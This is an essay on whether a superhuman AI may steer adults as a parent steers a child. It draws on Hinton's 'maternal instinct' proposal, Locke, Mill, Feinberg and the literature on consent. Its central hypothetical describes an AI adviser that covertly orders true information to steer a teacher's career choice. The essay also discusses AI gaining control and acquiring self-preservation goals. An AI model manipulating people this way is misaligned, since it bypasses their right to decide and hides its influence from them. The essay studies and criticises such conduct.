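# Parent and guardian analogies for superior minds that steer humans

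## The comparison and the terms it uses

Parent and guardian analogies compare a very capable AI's relationship to humans with a parent's relationship to a child, or a legal guardian's to a ward. They come up mostly in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. Some people there expect machines to become much better than humans at judging what is good for people. They hope such machines would look after people as a good parent does, which includes helping them run their own lives. Others object that adults are not children, or that nobody could check on a parent of this kind. The analogy also has a legal side, since courts already appoint guardians for some adults.

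### A career choice

Suppose a schoolteacher in her thirties asks an AI adviser whether she should retrain as an airline pilot. The adviser has years of her messages and can reliably predict that she would regret the move within three years. Everything it tells her is true, but it starts with the debt from flight training, then gives accounts by pilots who quit, and puts the information about salaries and contented pilots at the bottom of a long page that it expects her to skim. She stays in teaching and believes she made the decision herself.

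The adviser is a superior mind, meaning an AI that is far better than any human at predicting, planning and persuading. The better-known term is superintelligence, which *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (Mossakowski and Grass, 2026) reserves for systems that outdo every human expert across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Steering people doesn't require such broad ability, since an AI that was mediocre at chemistry could still predict what a person was going to do and persuade her to do something else.

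The adviser's change to the page is a nudge, which means it presents the options in a way that predictably alters what people choose, without removing any option or changing its cost much. The teacher could still enrol tomorrow at the same price. A canteen manager who moves the fruit to eye level is also nudging, but works from averages and will fail with many customers. The adviser has a model of one reader and could test thousands of layouts on that model before showing her any. If it can predict with near certainty which choice each layout will produce, her options stay open only in the sense that nothing blocks them.

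Paternalism is steering or overriding a person's choice for that person's own good, without their agreement. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism* defines it more narrowly, roughly as interference with someone's liberty of action for reasons that refer only to that person's own good. Its examples are mostly laws, such as those that make motorcyclists wear helmets or workers save for retirement. The adviser might not be paternalistic under this definition, because it coerces nobody. Dworkin even exempts truth-in-advertising laws, because they only supply information that rational people want before they decide. That exemption probably doesn't cover the adviser, since a rational reader would also want to know that the order of the page had a purpose. Because a good enough persuader never needs to coerce, the wider definition, which includes the adviser, is more useful for discussing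 a superior mind.

Philosophers divide paternalism into soft and hard. A soft paternalist steers people only when their choice is not properly informed or voluntary, while a hard paternalist also steers people who know the facts and choose freely. (Some writers instead use "soft" for gentle methods, which would make every nudge soft.) Dworkin's example is a motorcyclist who rides without a helmet. A soft paternalist has grounds to stop him if he underestimates the chance of a crash, but not if he understands the risk and prefers the wind in his hair. If the teacher has no idea how many nights pilots spend away from home, the adviser's steering is soft, although the adviser could simply have told her. If she knows the facts and would rather try and regret it than never try, the steering is hard.

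The remaining term is autonomy, which means having both the capacity and the standing to run one's own life by one's own judgement and values. The teacher still has the capacity, since she can weigh up a career as well as she could last week. But the adviser has bypassed her standing, her claim to be the one who decides.

Dworkin finds two separate defences of autonomy in *On Liberty*, the 1859 essay by the philosopher John Stuart Mill. The first is that outsiders who interfere in people's lives will usually get it wrong, because ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances better than outsiders can and care more about how their lives go. The second applies whatever the results, because being able to choose is, in Dworkin's words, "a good that is independent of the wisdom of what is chosen". Mill thought that a person's own way of living is best "because it is his own mode".

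A superior mind is a problem for the defence from results because the adviser, by stipulation, knows better than the teacher how she will feel in three years. Mill also allowed that others might care a great deal about one's welfare "in cases of strong personal attachment", and people who want a parental AI hope to build more or less that kind of attachment. He also doubted people's judgement about commitments that they make before they have any experience of them and cannot later undo. A change of career is a little like that, although the teacher could presumably go back to her school.

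Mill's objection to steering people depends largely on the value of choosing for oneself, which he claimed for people who had reached "the maturity of [their] faculties" but not for children. This restriction strengthens the comparison with parents, because if ordinary adults count as immature beside a superior mind, Mill's objection to steering them may no longer apply.

### Who has proposed it

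Most names for the role an AI might play, such as "tool", "coach" and "assistant", suit systems no more capable than their users. "Oracle" and "genie" allow for greater powers, but an oracle doesn't care what people do with its answers, and a genie would grant a malicious or ill-informed wish as readily as a good one. The parent analogy appeals to people who want a powerful AI that cares how things turn out and will sometimes refuse requests.

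The most hopeful form of the comparison casts humanity as the child and superintelligence as a parent with five features. The parent aims for the child's autonomy, so it cares for the child while respecting the child's need to act for itself. It provides a protected space where the child can explore and make small mistakes without catastrophe. It offers scaffolding, which is help fitted to what a learner cannot yet do alone and withdrawn as skill grows. It supports the child in forming an identity and respects values that differ from its own. Finally, it would put the child's life before its own.

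The teacher's adviser measures up poorly against this list. Flight school would probably have been a mistake she could survive and learn from, and a parent like the one described might well have let her enrol. So someone can accept the comparison without approving of the nudge.

The best-known advocate of a parental AI is Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who did much of the early work on neural networks and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. In August 2025 he told Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas, that developers should build "maternal instincts" into their models. Egan's CNN article *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive* gives Hinton's reasoning. Hinton thinks technology companies' plan to keep humans dominant and AI submissive will fail, because systems much smarter than people will get around any restraint. They might control people as easily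 as an adult bribes a three-year-old with sweets. He also argues that any capable agent will soon acquire two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control. If outside restraints will fail, safety has to come from what the AI cares about.

Hinton then looked for a precedent in which a less intelligent party controls a more intelligent one, and could find only "a mother being controlled by her baby". He concluded, "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me." He conceded that it was unclear how anyone would build such an instinct.

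The word "controlled" overstates what the precedent supports. A crying baby has a strong hold on its mother's attention, but she decides what is wrong and what to do about it. This is decent evidence that a stronger mind can stay devoted to a weaker one, but poor evidence that the weaker one would be in charge. Hinton's comparison also leaves out growing up. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying, "They will be the mothers, and we will be the babies." The five-feature version is about raising a child to independence, whereas Hinton's concern is that the baby should survive.

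In an interview that Zhao (2025) reported that December, Hinton expected the maternal instinct to last in a machine that could rewrite its own code. Most human mothers would refuse to switch off their maternal feelings to make life easier, because they know the child would suffer, and Hinton thought a properly designed AI would refuse for the same reason. By October 2026 he seems to have been treating this as an open question. EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026), drawing on the Spanish news agency EFE, reports that he asked at the Starmus science festival in Tenerife whether developers could create a protective disposition that survives self-modification at all. The argument from mothers works only if the AI already cares when it considers the change. It doesn't show how to instil that care or how to prevent an AI from losing it by accident.

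### Replies to Hinton

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who runs the company World Labs, spoke at the same conference and called Hinton's proposal "the wrong way to frame it". Li wants AI that preserves "human dignity and human agency", and said that nobody should be asked to give up their dignity because a tool is powerful. Emmett Shear, who was briefly interim chief executive of OpenAI and now runs the alignment company Softmax, preferred collaborative relationships between people and AI. Both replies are short, as Egan reports them, and neither addresses Hinton's claim that people will be unable to keep control anyway. Li's reply does identify the agency people would lose under the maternal analogy, since babies have no say in how a household is run.

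Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, replied more warmly. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, LeCun described the proposal as a simplified version of "objective-driven AI", a design he had advocated for years. Engineers would build a system so that it could act only to complete the objectives people give it, within fixed guardrails. These would include empathy and subservience to humans, along with many low-level rules such as not running people over. LeCun compared the guardrails to the instincts that evolution gave parents.

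Hinton and LeCun seem to agree only in part. Hinton expects subservience to fail, and a parent who had to complete whatever objectives a toddler set would hardly be acting as a parent. LeCun also pointed out that people protect and befriend helpless animals of other species, including some they might otherwise eat. This broadens Hinton's precedent, though perhaps not in a reassuring way.

Other critics doubt that a machine can care at all. In New York in May 2026, Hinton said that companies were creating beings and putting little effort into making them care about people. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus answered that language models are not beings. *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Marcus regards them as interactive fiction, trained to predict the language of real beings. The philosopher Paul Thagard similarly objects that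 maternal feeling in humans depends on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack. Neither point is decisive here, because whether an AI feels anything may matter less to the person it looks after than whether it reliably acts for her good, including when its situation changes. But Thagard's objection does weaken the inference from human mothers, because their reliability may come from the very mechanisms he lists.

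In *AI's 'maternal instinct' reveals a narrow view of gender roles*, the columnist Marie Boran (2026) objects to the analogy's picture of motherhood. Boran calls it sexist, though not necessarily in intent, because it assumes that care is feminine, that self-sacrifice comes naturally to women, and that responsibility falls to mothers by default. Boran adds that the idea of a maternal instinct is shaky and fits poorly with the varied realities of pregnancy, birth and caregiving.

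Much of this would go away if Hinton said "parental" instead, but Boran's remarks about power would still apply. A small and privileged group builds these systems, and Boran expects the systems to reflect the outlook of that group and of the people it is paid to serve. That is a reason to ask whose good an AI parent would pursue. Boran also quotes Hinton's reason for preferring a mother to an assistant, which is that "you can't fire your mother". Hinton sees this as an advantage, but anyone worried about a bad mother would be more likely to see it as the problem.

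### Raising an AI, and keeping humans as pets

Two other comparisons sound similar but lead to different conclusions. In one, humans are the parents. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, suggested in 1950 that instead of programming an adult mind, engineers might build a "child machine" and educate it. Mossakowski and Grass develop this idea into what they call autonomy-supporting parenting of AI. They observe that current methods treat an AI as an optimiser that people must constrain from outside. They think this becomes inadequate once an AI has plausibly become a subject, roughly a self with its own norms, inner continuity and authority about its own mental states. Humans should then, in their view, loosen control in stages until the AI is an independent party with whom they negotiate. One reason they give is that permanent control over a more capable being could provoke the rebellion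 it is meant to prevent.

When asked about training data, Hinton also cast humans as the parents, replying, "Would you teach your child to read on the diaries of serial killers?" Both versions can be true of the same AI at different times, but they raise different moral questions. When humans are the parents, the AI's freedom is at stake, and the parents start with more power and later lose that advantage, as human parents often do. When the AI is the parent, the freedom at stake is that of people who were already adults when it arrived. Some who favour the AI-as-parent image also dislike the reverse because it implies that AI will outlive and replace humans, as children do their parents.

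The other comparison treats humans as pets. Writers often credit the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky with the remark that, if people are lucky, the machines might keep them as pets. This prospect bears on whether kind treatment is enough for freedom. A good owner knows more than the dog and wants it to be well, but nobody raises a dog to leave home and manage its own affairs. A parental AI that never gave up control over humans would be hard to distinguish from a kind owner.

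### The argument in premises

Few advocates of the comparison set it out as an argument. Written out, it would go something like this:

1. A child is less competent than its parent to judge what is good for the child.
2. The parent aims at the child's good.
3. The parent's steering builds the child's autonomy, and then it ends.
4. The parent answers to others for how the steering goes.
5. For these reasons, the parent may steer the child.
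6. A superior mind stands to adults as a parent stands to a child.
7. So a superior mind may steer adults.

The argument depends mostly on step 6. A superior mind resembles a parent in being more competent, but that doesn't establish the other resemblances. If parents may steer children for all four of the reasons given, a superior mind has to match them on all four, or someone has to show that the missing ones were never needed. A defender could try to show this for accountability, for example, by arguing that parents answer to others only because some parents are ignorant or cruel, and that a wise and loving guardian would need no supervision. Each of the four premises needs its own test, first for parents and then for an AI, and so does the step from children to adults.

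The conclusion is also vague about how much steering it permits. Parents may send a seven-year-old to bed, but they may not secretly intercept a seventeen-year-old's mail to choose the teenager's friends. Even if an argument of this form were sound, it would not settle which decisions a superior mind may steer or whether it may do so in secret.

The schoolteacher's adviser meets the premise about competence, because the example stipulates that its prediction is reliable. It may meet the premise about aims, if it is working for her and not for, say, an education ministry that is short of teachers. But it does not make her any better at choosing careers, and it has no plan to stop steering her. It also answers to no one for what it did, and she cannot hold it to account because she does not know that it did anything.

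## What justifies parents in steering children

Almost everyone agrees that parents may put a toddler to bed against her will, but the usual explanation, that she doesn't know what is good for her, is incomplete. If knowing better were enough, the wisest couple on a street could take charge of every child on it, and a daughter could start running her father's life once her judgement was better than his. The best-known philosophical accounts of parental power therefore rest on more than a parent's better judgement, though they disagree about what else is needed.

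### Locke on a temporary power

The English philosopher John Locke wrote about parental power in order to attack a theory about kings. Sir Robert Filmer had argued that monarchs inherit absolute power from Adam, the first father, and Locke wanted to show that fathers never had such power to pass on. In *Of Paternal Power*, a chapter of his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), he begins by objecting to the name. Mothers have as good a claim to children's obedience as fathers do, so "parental power" would be more accurate, and a power that two people share is an awkward model for rule by a single monarch.

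Locke also thought that all people are equal, and small children look like an exception. He answers that children do not start out in full equality but "are born to it". He allows that age, virtue or talent can raise some people above others, but thinks this gives them no authority over anyone. For him, adults are equal only in their right not to live under another person's will, and a child gains this right when she can use it.

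Locke thinks an infant cannot yet use her freedom because she cannot reason. On his account, a free person directs her own life within the bounds of a law she can understand, and people discover the most basic law, the law of nature, by reasoning. An infant does not know this law, so she has nothing to direct herself by. Until she can reason, someone who understands the law must choose for her. Locke compares this subjection to swaddling clothes, which age and reason loosen until they drop off.

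Locke argues that parents' power comes from their duty to preserve, feed and educate the children they have brought into the world, so it extends only as far as that duty requires. They may use discipline that makes their children healthy, upright and useful to themselves and others, and poor parents may make children work for their keep. This power falls short of what Locke calls "absolute arbitrary dominion". If a father dies without naming a guardian, the law appoints one.

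Locke illustrates the point with a child king. If Filmer were right and Adam's true heir came to the throne as a newborn, the baby would be sovereign but would still have to obey his mother, nurse and tutors while they prepared him to rule. Locke says his own son should be free at the age when the boy's monarch is fit to govern. The same standard applies to a king, a father and a son, and a son who meets it is free even if his father is still much wiser.

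Each premise in the argument for a parental AI has a counterpart in Locke. He says that the child lacks reason, that God has given parents "suitable inclinations of tenderness", that their government of the child is a temporary education, and that they answer to God for it. Answering to God might do little to help a child whose parents beat her, but Locke clearly thought that parents look after their children on God's behalf and do not own them.

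Locke keeps people who never acquire reason under the government of others for life. Since education cannot justify that, it has to rest on the duty of care alone. A defender of permanent AI guardianship could quote this passage, but would have to show that ordinary adults fall short of the reason Locke requires. Showing that they have less of it than their guardian would not be enough.

### Mill's exception for children

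Mill exempts children, and anyone else below the legal age of adulthood, from his ban on coercing people for their own good because people who still need others to look after them also need protection from their own actions. (He left out whole peoples as well, which is much harder to defend.)

He says little about which faculties have to mature before the ban applies. Dworkin suggests that children lack some of the emotional and cognitive capacities needed for fully rational decisions, such as the ability to put off a pleasure for any length of time. He says how far children fall short is an empirical question. But the shortfall, together with the serious and permanent harm a child can come to, means that a parent not only may restrict her but has a duty to.

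Danger matters as much as incapacity in justifying interference. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* reads Mill as accepting interference only when someone's decision is both defective and harmful to that person. A four-year-old who insists on wearing her swimsuit over her coat may have decided badly, but the choice does little harm, and her incapacity alone is no reason to stop her.

Mill also put a time limit on society's authority to steer children. He argues later in *On Liberty* that society has the whole of a person's early life to make her capable of rational conduct. If many people still grow up as mere children, society has itself to blame and cannot use its failure to justify continuing to control them. On this view, a guardian that had charge of someone for twenty years and taught her nothing would have a weaker claim to continue than it had at the start.

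### Feinberg on the open future

Locke and Mill mostly explain why parents may steer children, while Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher of law, was more interested in the limits on that steering. His 1980 essay *The Child's Right to an Open Future* describes a class of rights that adults hold in trust for a child. A baby cannot yet exercise a right to walk down the street, but anyone who cut off the baby's legs would violate that right in advance. Parents can likewise violate a child's future right to choose her own work, beliefs or way of life by ensuring that she has only one option when she grows up.

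This restricts even steering that makes a child happy. Feinberg discusses Amish parents who wanted to end their children's schooling after the eighth grade and won their case in the US Supreme Court in 1972. An Amish upbringing may well produce contented farmers, but the worry is that it also rules out careers such as medicine or engineering before the child is old enough to consider them.

No upbringing keeps everything open. A girl who practises the violin for three hours a day probably won't become a gymnast, and a girl whose parents make her try everything may end up good at nothing. It also isn't clear how a child whose parents shaped her tastes could count as choosing for herself. *Autonomy and Paternalism* (Phipps-Morgan, 2012) describes Feinberg's answer, from his later book *Harm to Self*. A newborn contributes very little to her own character, but her genes and early surroundings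 give her development a "slant". Parents who care about the adult she will become should notice this slant and work with it. She contributes more each year, and by adulthood her character is partly her own work, which Feinberg thinks is as much self-creation as any real person can have.

### Schapiro on the unsettled will

None of this quite explains why overriding a child seems different in kind from overriding an adult who makes equally bad decisions. Cholbi (2016), in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, argues that paternalism is wrong because it puts one's own judgement in place of another person's rational will, and that people deserve deference even when they use that will without full competence. If he is right, a foolish adult and a foolish child should both get their way, unless some other difference between them matters.

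The Kantian philosopher Tamar Schapiro argues in *What Is a Child?* (1999) that parents may steer a young child because she does not yet have a settled will of her own to override. The child has desires, but no stable point of view from which she ranks them and takes responsibility for the result. Schapiro compares her to a people that has not yet formed a state. One faction may be strongest today, but without a constitution nothing it does counts as the country's decision. Similarly, a father who refuses his three-year-old a fifth biscuit is overruling only the impulse that is strongest at that moment. Schapiro sees play as one way children work towards a settled will, by trying out characters that they can drop again. In her view, adults have a duty to help children out of this condition and not to take advantage of it.

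This view fits how people treat small children, who mostly get a lesson for behaviour that people would resent in an adult. It fits older children less well. A girl who gives up meat at nine and sticks to it through three years of family barbecues seems to have a settled will about meat. Plenty of adults change their deepest commitments every few months, and the philosopher Francis Schrag doubted that any line between children and adults could matter so much morally. A will probably settles sooner in some parts of life than in others, so a parent may have lost the right to choose a child's diet while still having the right to choose her bedtime. The schoolteacher with the AI adviser is a clear case, because she is a settled person who can make her own choice, however badly she might choose between teaching and flying.

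### Developmental paternalism

What these accounts have in common supports a particular kind of steering, developmental paternalism, which means paternalism justified by its building the capacity that will make it unnecessary. It has four conditions:

1. The person really does lack some capacity at present.
2. The steering aims at giving her that capacity.
3. No lighter steering would work.
4. The steering comes to an end.

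Two parents each have an eight-year-old who has to cross a busy road to get to school. One practises with her son. At first she holds his hand and explains what she is looking for. Then she asks him to say when it is safe, then she lets go, and a few months later she watches from her side of the road while he crosses alone. The other parent drives their child to the school gate every day.

Neither child can cross safely, and both parents are acting for their child's good. The parent who drives may even be serving their child better this year, since practice carries some risk. But only the other parent is teaching her son to cross safely. By fourteen, he can go where he likes, while the boy who is driven still needs a lift, and his parent can still truthfully say that it would be dangerous to let him walk.

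Steering a child for welfare alone has no natural stopping point. Driving a child to school isn't wrong, and some roads have no pavement, but on any single morning the car is safer than the walk, so welfare that morning always favours driving. A parent who looks further ahead has a welfare reason to teach the child to walk alone, because parents grow old and have jobs, and the child will one day have to manage without them. A driver who never tired and was always available would lack even this reason. Such a driver would see the lessons as pure risk unless it also valued the child's ability to get about alone.

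The requirement to steer no more than necessary comes from Dworkin, who proposed it for legislation. If the state can achieve its purpose without restricting liberty, it must do so, even at great expense or inconvenience. He also puts a heavy burden of proof on the authorities, who must show what harm they are preventing and how likely it is, while citizens need not show that their choices are good for them. His reason is that lawmakers have large supplies of "ignorance, ill-will and stupidity". An advocate of a superior mind could reply that it would have none of these. But developmental paternalism has another reason to steer lightly, because children learn to judge traffic by practising. A mother who still gripped her son's wrist when he was twelve would keep him from learning to cross the road himself.

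Parental authority can end gradually. Locke mentions that the English law of his time supposed people could govern themselves at twenty-one, and sometimes sooner, and he compares parental authority to swaddling clothes that loosen by degrees. In many jurisdictions today, adolescents can validly accept life-saving medical treatment but not necessarily refuse it. Tucker, in *Developing Autonomy and Transitional Paternalism*, discusses the philosopher Neil Manson's theory that this asymmetry results from adults sharing their power to decide with a young person before handing it over. Tucker objects that sharing alone doesn't produce the asymmetry, because there are two ways to share. If either party's agreement is enough, the adolescent can authorize treatment herself, but her refusal alone can't prevent it. If both must agree, she can veto treatment but can't authorize it alone. Either way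 she has a power that she lacked at ten, and a parent who claims to be preparing a child for independence should be able to point to a change like this.

### The wager on later agreement

Parents usually can't get a child's agreement in advance, so they steer first and hope that she will see the point when she is older. Dworkin describes parental paternalism as "a wager by the parent on the child's subsequent recognition" that the restrictions were wise. The wager is on later approval, meaning that the steered person endorses the steering afterwards, and Dworkin intends it as a limit on parents. A father may make his daughter learn to swim although she hates the water, because she will probably be glad of it at twenty, but he may not take her out of school to mind his shop, because she probably won't be glad of that.

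Dworkin did not take the idea much further, but Carter (1977), in *Justifying Paternalism*, built a theory on it for adults as well as children. Carter argues that people have a right against interference, and that paternalism is justified when they have given up that right by actually consenting, either beforehand or afterwards. People can consent afterwards explicitly or, in the wording Van De Veer (1979) quotes in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent*, by being "disposed to consent" if asked or given a relevant piece of information. Carter excludes consent that the interference itself brought about. According to Phipps-Morgan, this means that the steerer may not win people over by brainwashing them, distorting their desires or beliefs, or keeping relevant facts from them.

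One problem is that being glad of something isn't the same as having permitted it. In an example from a later book by Van De Veer, thugs knock a man out, and he misses a flight that then explodes with everyone on board. He is grateful to be alive, but this hardly makes the assault acceptable. Chwang (2009) uses the case in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent* to separate consent from gratitude. For Chwang, consenting to something, before or after it happens, means not minding it, in the practical sense of giving up any claim to compensation. The man may still press charges despite his gratitude. Similarly, the schoolteacher might be delighted that she never became a pilot and still mind a great deal how the adviser arranged the page.

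Van De Veer also objected that a wager on later consent can fail through bad luck. A child might die in an accident before she is old enough to approve of anything, and it would be strange if that made her bedtime unjust. Chwang replies that steering is justified either by a reasonable expectation of consent or by actual consent, and that later consent meets either standard as well as earlier consent does. Relying on earlier consent can also go wrong through bad luck, as when a surgeon operates on a patient who refused yesterday because someone has forged the consent form. Chwang's reply seems right, but it is less helpful with adults who are refusing now. As Phipps-Morgan points out, an adult's present refusal is better evidence of what she wants than a forecast of how she will feel later.

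### When upbringing produces the approval

A more serious difficulty is that parents shape the person who will later judge them. A couple in a strict sect might forbid their son to mix with outsiders and teach him that outsiders are wicked, and at thirty he might thank them for the rule. Chwang notes that in ordinary families too, nearly all successful parents restrict their children while teaching them values that later lead them to find the restrictions reasonable. The title of David Archard's 1993 article, *Self-justifying paternalism*, is a good name for the problem.

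Chwang replies that some ways of causing approval are legitimate and others are not. Brainwashing is illegitimate because it bypasses a person's reasoning, and it would equally spoil consent given in advance. We can also go back to what a brainwashed adult thought before, whereas a child brought up in a sect has no earlier opinion. Chwang admits that he has no worked-out account of which causes are acceptable. We would badly need one for a superior mind, because it might get its way using only true statements and good timing.

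A made-up example shows how strongly a grown child's approval can support the claim that her parents steered her well. Suppose parents steer 100 children well and 100 badly, so the chance that a given child was steered well is 50%. When the children have grown up, 90 of the well-steered approve of how their parents treated them, and so do 30 of the badly steered. (Thirty isn't absurdly high, since people remember their childhoods fondly and tend to make light of what upset them at the time.) Of the 120 who approve, 90 were steered well, so a grown child's approval raises the chance that her steering was good from 50% to 75%.

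If a superb persuader does the steering instead, it might win the approval of 99 of the people it steered well and 97 of those it steered badly. Of these 196 people, 99 had good steering, or about 50.5%, so an observer learns almost nothing from their approval.

Approval multiplies the odds that the steering was good by the approval rate for good steering divided by the rate for bad. For the parents this ratio is 90/30, or 3, which turns even odds into three to one. For the persuader it is 99/97, or about 1.02. The persuader may still steer well, but approval is very weak evidence that it does. If there were already a 95% chance that its steering was good, approval would raise that only to about 95.1%. Disapproval would be informative, since three of the four people who complain had bad steering, but very few people complain.

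Asking more people helps less than one might hope. If the persuader applied a single policy that was either good for everyone or bad for everyone, and 100 out of 100 people independently approved, the chance that the policy was good would rise from 50% to about 88.5%. This calculation assumes that people approve of good steering 99% of the time and bad steering 97% of the time. Nobody could find out those rates without a separate way of telling good steering from bad, and anyone who had one wouldn't need the approval.

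The persuader is an even bigger problem for Carter's theory, in which approval gives permission and isn't merely evidence. Without the rule against manufactured approval, 97% of the persuader's bad steering would count as justified. The theory therefore relies on that rule to exclude nearly all of the persuader's bad steering, and someone has to be able to apply it.

Children's approval of how they were raised is some evidence that their parents raised them well, largely because parents are mediocre persuaders. Children also listen to friends, teachers and grandparents, and many fifteen-year-olds reject things because their parents favour them. A mother who raises her son badly therefore has a fair chance of learning that he disapproves. Dworkin describes parental paternalism as a wager that the child will later see the restrictions as wise, and this wager limits what parents may do only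 because the child might not.

### Three possible repairs

An obvious solution is to seek approval from people whom the steerer has not influenced. For parents, this might mean an aunt or a schoolteacher. These outsiders needn't be very good judges. If they approve of 80% of good steering and 40% of bad, their approval raises the chance that the steering is good from 50% to 67%, which makes it much stronger evidence than approval from the persuader's own grateful wards.

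However, outsiders bring their own values. In *Internal and External Paternalism*, Ben-Moshe describes a doctor who gives blood to a Jehovah's Witness against the patient's wishes because their society considers such religious beliefs mistaken. People from that society might well approve, but their approval would show little about whether the doctor had served the patient according to the patient's own values. A superior mind that everyone consults also raises a practical difficulty, since the aunt and the schoolteacher will have been consulting it too. Some group would have to stay outside its influence and still know enough about what it was doing to judge it.

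Approval given far enough in advance avoids the problem of influence. In Dworkin's example, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens' song without going to them, so he has his sailors tie him to the mast and orders them to ignore his later pleas for release. They may keep him tied up because he foresaw this change of mind. The schoolteacher could make a similar arrangement, for instance by telling her adviser to hold any resignation letter for a month.

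But Odysseus agreed to one measure against one danger. Agreeing to let an AI do whatever is best would be closer to what Dworkin calls a blank cheque, and he thinks that even rational people who want protection from their own mistakes would set careful limits. They might insure themselves against decisions that are far-reaching, dangerous and irreversible, and accept something like an enforced waiting period. They would also want a way out. Phipps-Morgan imagines a dieter who asks a friend to stop her from overeating at a feast, but who calmly reconsiders at the table and decides that dieting doesn't suit her. The friend should let her eat. Mill would not enforce even a voluntary contract to become a slave, because it would give away all of a person's later choices, and permanent consent to an AI's steering might be void for a similar reason.

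The remaining fix is to count approval only after full disclosure. Someone would show the schoolteacher how the adviser ordered the page, what it predicted she would skim and which other layouts it had tried, then ask whether she minded. This would catch steering that depends on secrecy. If disclosure cut approval of bad steering from 97% to 60%, and approval of good steering only from 99% to 95%, her approval would raise an even chance that the steering was good to about 61%. That is an improvement, but a smaller one than ordinary parents get without disclosing anything.

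It also matters who writes the account of how a person was steered. A superb persuader could describe its methods with complete accuracy, but in the order most likely to win the person over, so someone else would have to write it. Disclosure also cannot undo an upbringing. A man raised in a strict sect may know exactly how his parents formed his beliefs and be grateful to them for it.

Ben-Moshe suggests a further test for such cases, whether the person could have come to accept the steerer's standard through her own deliberation or only through some "nonrational conversion". The boy who learns to cross the road passes easily, since he can see for himself why he had to wait at the kerb. The test is harder to apply when the steerer is a mind that can supply any line of reasoning on request, because the person may sincerely feel that she reached the conclusion by herself. The test also encourages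 the steerer to appeal to what the person would want if she were wiser. Dworkin distrusted such appeals and saw nothing to gain from pretending that an interference with people's liberty was something else.

Adults leave a record of what they cared about before anyone steered them. In one of Ben-Moshe's cases, a man of forty-two asks his doctors to turn off his ventilator a few days after a riding accident paralyses him. Two years earlier, he had told his wife that he would never prefer death to life, whatever his physical condition. The doctors have both wishes to consider, though it is debatable which they should follow. A newborn has no earlier wishes that could count against her parents' plans. Parents have to wager partly because they cannot yet ask their child what she wants, whereas an adviser can ask a schoolteacher in her thirties before steering her.

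## Steering that builds the ability to choose and steering that replaces it

Developmental paternalism covers the parent who teaches a child to cross the road, but not the one who drives the child to school every day. Which parent a particular helper resembles is largely an empirical question, and answering it requires taking the help away and seeing what the person can do.

### Scaffolding

The psychologists David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross introduced the idea of scaffolding in 1976, after watching a tutor help three- to five-year-olds build a pyramid from interlocking wooden blocks. In their definition, quoted in teaching material from the online course provider Alison, the adult controls "those elements of the task that are initially beyond the learner's capacity". The child can then concentrate on the parts she can manage. The tutor got the children interested in the pyramid, reduced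 the number of blocks they had to think about, pointed out when two pieces didn't fit, and kept them from giving up in frustration.

Wood's work on tutoring also produced a simple rule, which is to give more help after a failure and less after a success. Suppose a four-year-old girl is stuck while trying to join some blocks. The tutor starts with a general suggestion, such as asking whether she can find two that go together. If that fails, the tutor tells her to look for one with a hole in it, and then points to the right block if she still can't find it. Next the tutor might line up two blocks so that the girl only has to push, and as a last resort joins them while she watches. Each time the girl succeeds, the tutor gives one level less help.

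Withdrawing help is part of the rule, so nobody has to decide separately when to stop. A girl who keeps succeeding soon gets no help. Alison's material compares the tutor's support to the wooden frame that holds up a brick arch during construction. Builders need the frame to make the arch, but they can remove it once the arch is finished and can stand on its own.

The rule also requires the learner to fail now and then, because failure is how the tutor finds out that she needs more help. A helper that prevented every mistake would never learn which ones the child could now avoid by herself. This is awkward for a guardian that wants above all to keep its ward from harm, because it would have to allow some mistakes it could easily prevent, choosing ones that do little enough harm to be worth making.

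Children want to help before they are old enough to judge what someone else can nearly do alone. *Development of Helping and Tutoring Skills in Children* (Wood, 2021) describes an experiment with toddlers who had learned to get a cookie out of a transparent tube. When another toddler tried and became frustrated, children of eighteen months to two years helped without prompting. If developers managed to build only Hinton's maternal instinct into an AI, it might do a great deal for people without teaching them much.

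The 1976 study is weaker evidence for scaffolding than its fame implies. Hendrick, in *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding*, points out that it was a descriptive paper. A description of one tutor's good practice does not show that children learn more from it than from some other kind of teaching. Educators later merged the study with the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky's theory of the "zone of proximal development", the gap between what a child can do alone and what she can do with a more capable partner. The study's task with blocks gave the abstract theory a concrete example, which made the combination look like a tested method.

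### What surveys of parents can show

A larger body of research examines how children fare when their parents support their autonomy, for instance by giving reasons and offering choices, and when their parents overprotect them. Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many surveys, generally link autonomy support to better well-being and overprotection to more anxiety and depression. The correlations are modest, mostly between about 0.1 and 0.3 in size.

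A correlation of 0.3 is modest. If both measures follow a bell curve, a child whose parents are in the top half for autonomy support has about a 60% chance of being in the top half for well-being, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. With a correlation of 0.15, the chance is about 55%.

Even these figures don't show that the parenting caused the difference. A child's anxiety may make parents more protective. Parents also pass on genes, so an anxious parent may have an anxious child whatever the house rules are. A dangerous street could make parents stricter and children more nervous. Often the same teenager answers questions about her parents and about herself, and a miserable week will affect both sets of answers. By following families over time, researchers can check whether the protectiveness or the anxiety came first, but this doesn't rule out a genetic explanation.

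Most of these surveys also measure how children feel or how they do at school, rather than the ability to run their own lives, which some steering is claimed to build. A happy eighteen-year-old with high scores may never have made a serious decision. Experiments that assign people to different kinds of help and then remove it are more informative, although they mostly involve adults and short tasks.

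### Nudges and boosts

The psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff distinguish nudges from what they call boosts. Nudges work with the abilities people already have, while boosts train a skill that people can use in other situations.

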